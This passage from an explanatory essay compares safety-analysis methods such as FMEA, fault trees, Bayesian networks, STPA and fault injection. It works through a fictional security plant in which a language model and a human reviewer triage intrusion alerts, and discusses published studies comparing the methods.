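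The published school cases are a small and unrepresentative share of all decisions. An alert that reviewers correctly cancel, with no police response, rarely makes the news. If the software misses a gun that a student carries past a camera and never fires, the miss may never become known. Counting news reports would therefore understate both how often reviewers succeed and how often the software misses a weapon.

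Minab has the same problem on a larger scale. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the other targets had outdated records, or how many errors reviewers caught before the first day. Without those numbers, the case supports neither side of the argument over whether AI makes targeting safer. Albergotti raises the possibility that autonomous weapons will prove safer overall. Shabibi argues there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm, and according to the article's headline, deaths rose when the military adopted AI. Deaths can rise even if each strike becomes more accurate, because the military carries out more strikes or strikes more crowded places. A fair comparison would need the number of strikes and the number of civilians near each one.

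Operators could answer some of these questions from data they already hold. Uber could use its driving logs to count how often the software changed a pedestrian's label and lost the track without a crash, and Omnilert could use its records to count how many cancelled alerts someone later reported to the police. A person familiar with Palantir's new checks told the Los Angeles Times that the checks had already caught some anomalies. Dividing the number of anomalies by the number of targets checked would give a first estimate of how often bad records reach the people who approve strikes, though it would leave out any the new checks miss.

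## How engineers look for failure chains in advance

Investigators worked out the failure chains at Tempe, Kenwood and Minab only afterwards. Safety engineers have methods for finding such chains before a system goes into use, and most of these methods are much older than generative models. At the plant, each method would reveal some chains that the others miss.

### Three rows of a failure table

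In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team starts from the components and lists the ways each one could fail, with the cause and effect of each failure. The team then scores each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10. A detection score of 10 means existing checks would almost never catch the failure. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000.

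Suppose the dismissed contractor returns at night on a permit that is still active, and the only remaining clue is that no badge reader recorded his entry. The model falsely writes that the badge log confirms he entered at gate 2, and the reviewer believes it. An FMEA would divide this chain into three rows, shown here with fictional scores.

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
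|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A permit stays active after the contract ends | Nobody tells the permit office | The intruder looks authorised | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| The model invents a badge entry | The badge field is empty | The paragraph contradicts the permit record, which delays the decision | 4 | 6 | 9 | 216 |
| The reviewer accepts the paragraph unchecked | Three minutes per alert and no link to the badge log | The reviewer closes a real threat | 9 | 5 | 9 | 405 |

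The table is useful even without the scores, because each cause suggests a remedy. Permits could expire with the contract, a program could compare badge claims with the log, and the reviewer's screen could link to that log. For the rows about the model, a team could start with *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), which sorts 15 failures into three groups: errors in the model's reasoning, faults in the prompt and context it receives, and operational problems. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) recommends FMEA for systems with language models, among other strategies that don't need probabilities.

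### The trouble with multiplying scores

The stale permit and the invented badge entry both score 216, although one lets an intruder through and the other causes a delay. Quality Digest (2020) gives a more extreme example from manufacturing. A defect that can kill a customer scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, while a minor annoyance scores 3, 8 and 10, so multiplying the scores gives 240 for both.

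The underlying objection is that the scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A failure with an occurrence score of 6 happens more often than one with a score of 3, but not necessarily twice as often. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) uses a five-point scale on which 1 stands for a probability of 0.01 per cent and 5 for 50 per cent, so a fivefold difference in score represents a 5,000-fold difference in probability. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) shows that two scenarios with the same multiplied score can differ in risk by a factor of almost a thousand. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on radiation treatment, averages the scores of several raters and acknowledges that this has the same weakness.

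A scoring scale is also easy to reverse by mistake. Sulaman and colleagues describe a detection score of 5 as a very high probability that existing checks will catch the cause. If they applied the scale as printed, the product of their scores is higher for failures that are easy to catch.

Newer standards no longer multiply the three scores. In 2019 the American and German car industries published a joint handbook that replaces the risk priority number with a rating called action priority, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). The team looks up the three scores in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. SAE International's engineering standard *J1739* (2021) also introduced this method, which would rank the stale permit above the invented badge entry.

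Action priority still rates one row at a time. Sulaman and colleagues describe this as a general limitation of FMEA, which analyses only a single cause of an effect. The invented badge entry scores only 4 for severity because, if the permit had correctly expired, the paragraph would contradict the permit record and the reviewer would probably investigate. If the permit is wrongly active, the same invention removes the last clue to the error. The reviewer's row has the opposite problem, since accepting a paragraph unchecked does harm only if the paragraph is wrong. A team could add rows for combinations, but 50 failures make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

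### A tree for a threat nobody acts on

Fault tree analysis handles combinations of failures by working backward from the harm. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). The analyst starts with one unwanted event, lists what could cause it, and does the same for each cause until the causes are simple enough to estimate. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient on their own, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together.

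For the plant, the unwanted event is that nobody acts on a real threat. With the rule that both sensors must fire, and the error rates from the earlier calculation, the tree is:

- Nobody acts on the threat (OR)
  - The fusion stage issues no alert (OR)
    - The vibration sensor misses the threat: 0.10
    - The camera misses the threat: 0.10
  - The model closes the alert: 0.15
  - The reviewer rejects the alert: 0.10

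An OR gate fails to trigger only if none of its causes occurs. If the causes are independent, the probability of the top event is therefore

1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90) = 0.38

This agrees with the forward calculation, which went stage by stage and showed that the plant failed to act on 3.8 threats in 10. Engineers call that forward calculation an event tree.

The tree also shows that the plant has no backup against misses, even though it has several stages. A minimal cut set is a group of causes that is enough to bring about the top event, but would not be if any cause were removed. This tree has four, each with a single cause, so the plant misses the threat if a sensor, the model or the reviewer misses it.

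The plant could add a backup by closing an alert only if the model and the reviewer separately decide to close it. That puts their errors under an AND gate. If the errors are independent, the two wrongly close 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5 per cent of real alerts, and the share of threats nobody acts on falls from 38 to about 20 per cent. Wasted trips rise from one every two days to about 7 a day, because both the model and the reviewer now have to recognise a false alarm before it is closed.

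### One cause under two branches

The 1.5 per cent is too low if the same stale permit misleads both the model and the reviewer. Suppose 5 per cent of real alerts involve such a permit and both of them close every one. Their overall error rates can still be 15 and 10 per cent if they wrongly close 10.5 and 5.3 per cent of the remaining real alerts. The share that both close is then

0.05 × 1 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.105 × 0.053 = 0.055

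This is nearly four times what the simple multiplication gives, although testing the model and the reviewer separately would give the same error rates as before. Nobody acts on about 23 per cent of threats, rather than 20 per cent.

A Bayesian network shows the dependence as a diagram. Each event is a node, an arrow runs from each cause to what it affects, and each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes' states. In the plant's network, one node represents whether the permit is stale, with arrows to "the model closes the alert" and "the reviewer closes the alert". Once it is known whether the permit is stale, knowing that the model made an error does not help predict whether the reviewer will make one.

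Engineers can also use the network to infer the likely cause of an error. If both wrongly closed an alert, the probability that a stale permit was involved is 0.05 ÷ 0.055, or about 90 per cent. The network also lets engineers compare remedies. Halving the reviewer's other mistakes would lower the share of real alerts that both close from 5.5 to only 5.3 per cent, whereas eliminating stale permits would lower it to about 0.6 per cent.

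An analyst can get the same answer from a fault tree by drawing the stale permit as its own event under both branches. With either method, somebody has to think of the shared cause and estimate how common it is. The 5 per cent used here is fictional. The tables also grow quickly, since a node with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 rows. The THERP formulas for dependence between people's errors need less detail, but they don't identify the shared cause.

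### When every component works as specified

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, looks for harm that can occur without any component breaking. Thomas (2018) illustrates the problem with an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in September 1993. Its software checked for at least 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing-gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down on one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The software, working as designed, delayed the wheel brakes for 4 seconds and the reverse thrusters for 9, and two people died.

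STPA treats a system as a set of controllers and the things they control. A controller can be a program, a language model, a reviewer or a manager. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) is a guide to using it on real projects. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and draws the control structure, then looks for unsafe control actions. For each action, there are four possibilities to consider:

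- the controller doesn't take it when it should
- the controller takes it when it is unsafe
- the controller takes it too early, too late or out of order
- the controller stops it too soon or continues it too long

The analyst then works out how each unsafe action could happen. Often the controller has a mistaken belief, and STPA uses the word "belief" even for a computer's record of the situation. In an example from *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a spacecraft's computer shuts off the landing thrusters in mid-air because vibration from the opening legs has produced a touchdown signal, and the computer's record therefore shows the craft on the ground.

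Suppose a technician at the plant puts the vibration sensor on the north fence into maintenance mode. The sensor then reports "no detection", as specified, so that the repair work doesn't flood the queue. The camera detects an intruder. The fusion stage applies its formula and calculates 0.19 per cent, as it would if the sensor had lost power. The model is instructed to close alerts below 0.2 per cent, so it closes this one and the reviewer never sees it.

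The unsafe control action is the model closing an alert while a sensor covering that fence is in maintenance. The mistaken assumption behind it is that the vibration sensor was working and detected nothing. An FMEA team might overlook this chain because no part has failed. In STPA, the analyst asks what feedback would correct the assumption. The answer extends the earlier rule about unpowered sensors, so that the model may close an alert only if every sensor covering that place has recently confirmed that it is working.

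The same approach covers cases where a manager wrongly blames the sensor for a miss and lowers the alarm threshold when the reviewer is already overloaded.

STPA's main weakness is that it does not produce probabilities. Engineers can use it to find the maintenance problem, but not to judge whether that problem matters more than a stale permit. A 2023 guide from VTT, a Finnish research organisation, treats ranking the results as an extension of the method. The plant could estimate the risk separately. If technicians service each sensor for an hour a month, each is in maintenance about 0.14 per cent of the time. That figure may understate the risk from deliberate threats, because an intruder who knows the schedule can choose that hour.

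*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a system much like the plant's later stages. Engineers have begun to use language models to analyse hazards, and the paper examines one such tool as a hazard itself. The tool's controllers are the language model, a layer of validators, a voting program, a gate that decides what leaves the tool, and the engineer on call. The paper argues that failures at this level arise from the tool built around the model, so a better model alone would not remove them.

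### How many hazards each method finds

Two studies have compared the methods directly, both on control software without a generative model. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner trained 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each method to a different system: a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students had to find safety requirements for the software, such as a rule that a train door must not open while the train is moving.

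| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA did best, even allowing for the extra time. But the shares in the first column add up to 100 per cent, so the study seems to have either found no overlap between the methods or counted a requirement once for each method that produced it. The column therefore measures each method's share of the total output, not how much of the danger it uncovered. The results come from nine group reports by beginners, who had up to two hours for each task. The STPA groups used nearly all of that time.

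Sulaman and colleagues found much less difference between FMEA and STPA when they applied both to a car's collision-avoidance system. They identified 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. Thirteen appeared in both lists, making 30 different hazards. A team would have missed nine of these with FMEA alone and eight with STPA alone.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed. If the methods find hazards independently, the total is about 21 × 22 ÷ 13, or 36, so about six would be on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because hazards that are hard to spot with one method are likely to be hard to spot with the other. Some STPA hazards also correspond to two FMEA hazards, so the count of 30 is itself approximate.

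For a plant with time for two analyses, using two different methods is probably better than using the same one twice. Neither study tested whether the listed hazards later caused accidents.

### Inserting known errors

All these methods depend on people imagining what could go wrong. Even careful study of past failures involves some guesswork. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent check of the unused evidence could have found the error in 74 per cent of their failed agent runs, but they did not rerun the agents with that check added.

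Fault injection replaces some of that guesswork with an experiment. Testers insert a known error into a working system and follow it downstream, as Singh and Pawar did with false figures in financial reports. For the plant, a tester could make the permit query time out and see what the model writes. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents software for such tests that can delay a model's response, make a tool time out or simulate a network error. It marks the fault in the same log that records normal runs.

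A test can mislead if the inserted fault never reaches its target. If the fusion stage repeats the failed permit query without reporting the retry and gets an answer, the model will look robust to a fault it never encountered. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) therefore compares the original message with the delivered one and analyses only faults that arrived. It inserts faults into messages such as tool results and the evidence that one agent passes to a verifier.

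Another recent approach is to measure how each agent responds to an error and use the results to predict how the whole system will respond. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran each question through a group of agents twice, once normally and once with false information inserted. A language model scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. In a simplified example, if one agent passes on half of a change and the next passes on 80 per cent of what it receives, the predicted effect at the end is 40 per cent of the original change (0.5 × 0.8). The full method tracks several kinds of error at once, including factual errors and hallucinations.

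The predictions ranked test conditions by vulnerability in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical prediction. This is encouraging for engineers who can't test every combination of faults, but the scores measure how much the text changes, not how likely the system is to fail. The systems had no sensors or human reviewers.

### Separating the effects of the stages

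In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a pipeline of four language-model stages solve 120 arithmetic word problems. They varied whether a false calculation and wrong answer were inserted after the first stage, and whether the later stages saw only the previous stage's output or the original problem as well. The table shows the share of problems solved by two of the four models tested.

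| Model | Inserted error | Previous output only | Original problem as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | No | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 20.8% | 60.0% |
| Phi-4 | No | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 19.2% | 58.3% |

When an error was inserted, showing the later stages the original problem raised accuracy by 39 points for both models. Without an error, it made almost no difference for Phi-4 but still raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 30 points, so most of Qwen3-14B's 39-point gain may come from repairing a poor pipeline instead of recovering from the error. A single direct request to Qwen3-14B solved 83.3 per cent of the problems, far more than the pipeline did when its later stages couldn't see them.

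When Bu and colleagues also replaced the words of the problem with blanks, the benefit disappeared, so it came from the content and not from a longer prompt. An extra "inspector" agent likewise helped only when it could see the problem. This supports giving the plant's reviewer the video and logs. Unlike a word problem, however, an alert does not contain all the information needed to assess it, such as whether a permit is out of date.

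The experiment has a factorial design, in which testers try every combination of the conditions. The plant could use the same design with one factor for each stage, which would make eight combinations: the permit record correctly shows the permit as expired or wrongly shows it as active, the model's paragraph is faithful or contains the invented badge entry, and the reviewer's screen shows the paragraph alone or with the badge log. The next table shows fictional results for how often reviewers wrongly close a staged threat.

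| Permit record | Paragraph | Paragraph alone | Paragraph and badge log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly expired | Faithful | 10% | 10% |
| Correctly expired | Invented badge entry | 20% | 12% |
| Wrongly active | Faithful | 30% | 30% |
| Wrongly active | Invented badge entry | 70% | 35% |

Without the badge log, the stale permit alone adds 20 points and the invention alone adds 10. If the effects simply added up, the two together would give 40 per cent, but they give 70. The extra 30 points are the interaction, the harm that arises only from the combination and does not appear in any single row of an FMEA. With the log on the screen, the interaction falls to 3 points, but the stale permit alone still adds 20.

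With 100 decisions in each combination, the plant could estimate the 30-point interaction to within about 16 points. The 800 decisions would take 40 hours at three minutes each, plus time for the harmless alerts mixed in. Each reviewer should see a case only once, and the test should use recorded or staged cases so that nobody closes a real threat because of an inserted error. Reviewers would probably miss fewer threats in the test than in ordinary work, because threats would appear much more often.

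The fixed paragraphs would measure only how reviewers respond to an invented badge entry. To measure how often the model invents one, the plant would have to run it on alerts with stale permits. If the model invented an entry in 5 per cent of them, reviewers without the log would wrongly close 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 70 = 32 per cent of these threats. Stopping the inventions would lower that only to 30 per cent, while correcting the permits would lower it to about 10.5 per cent.
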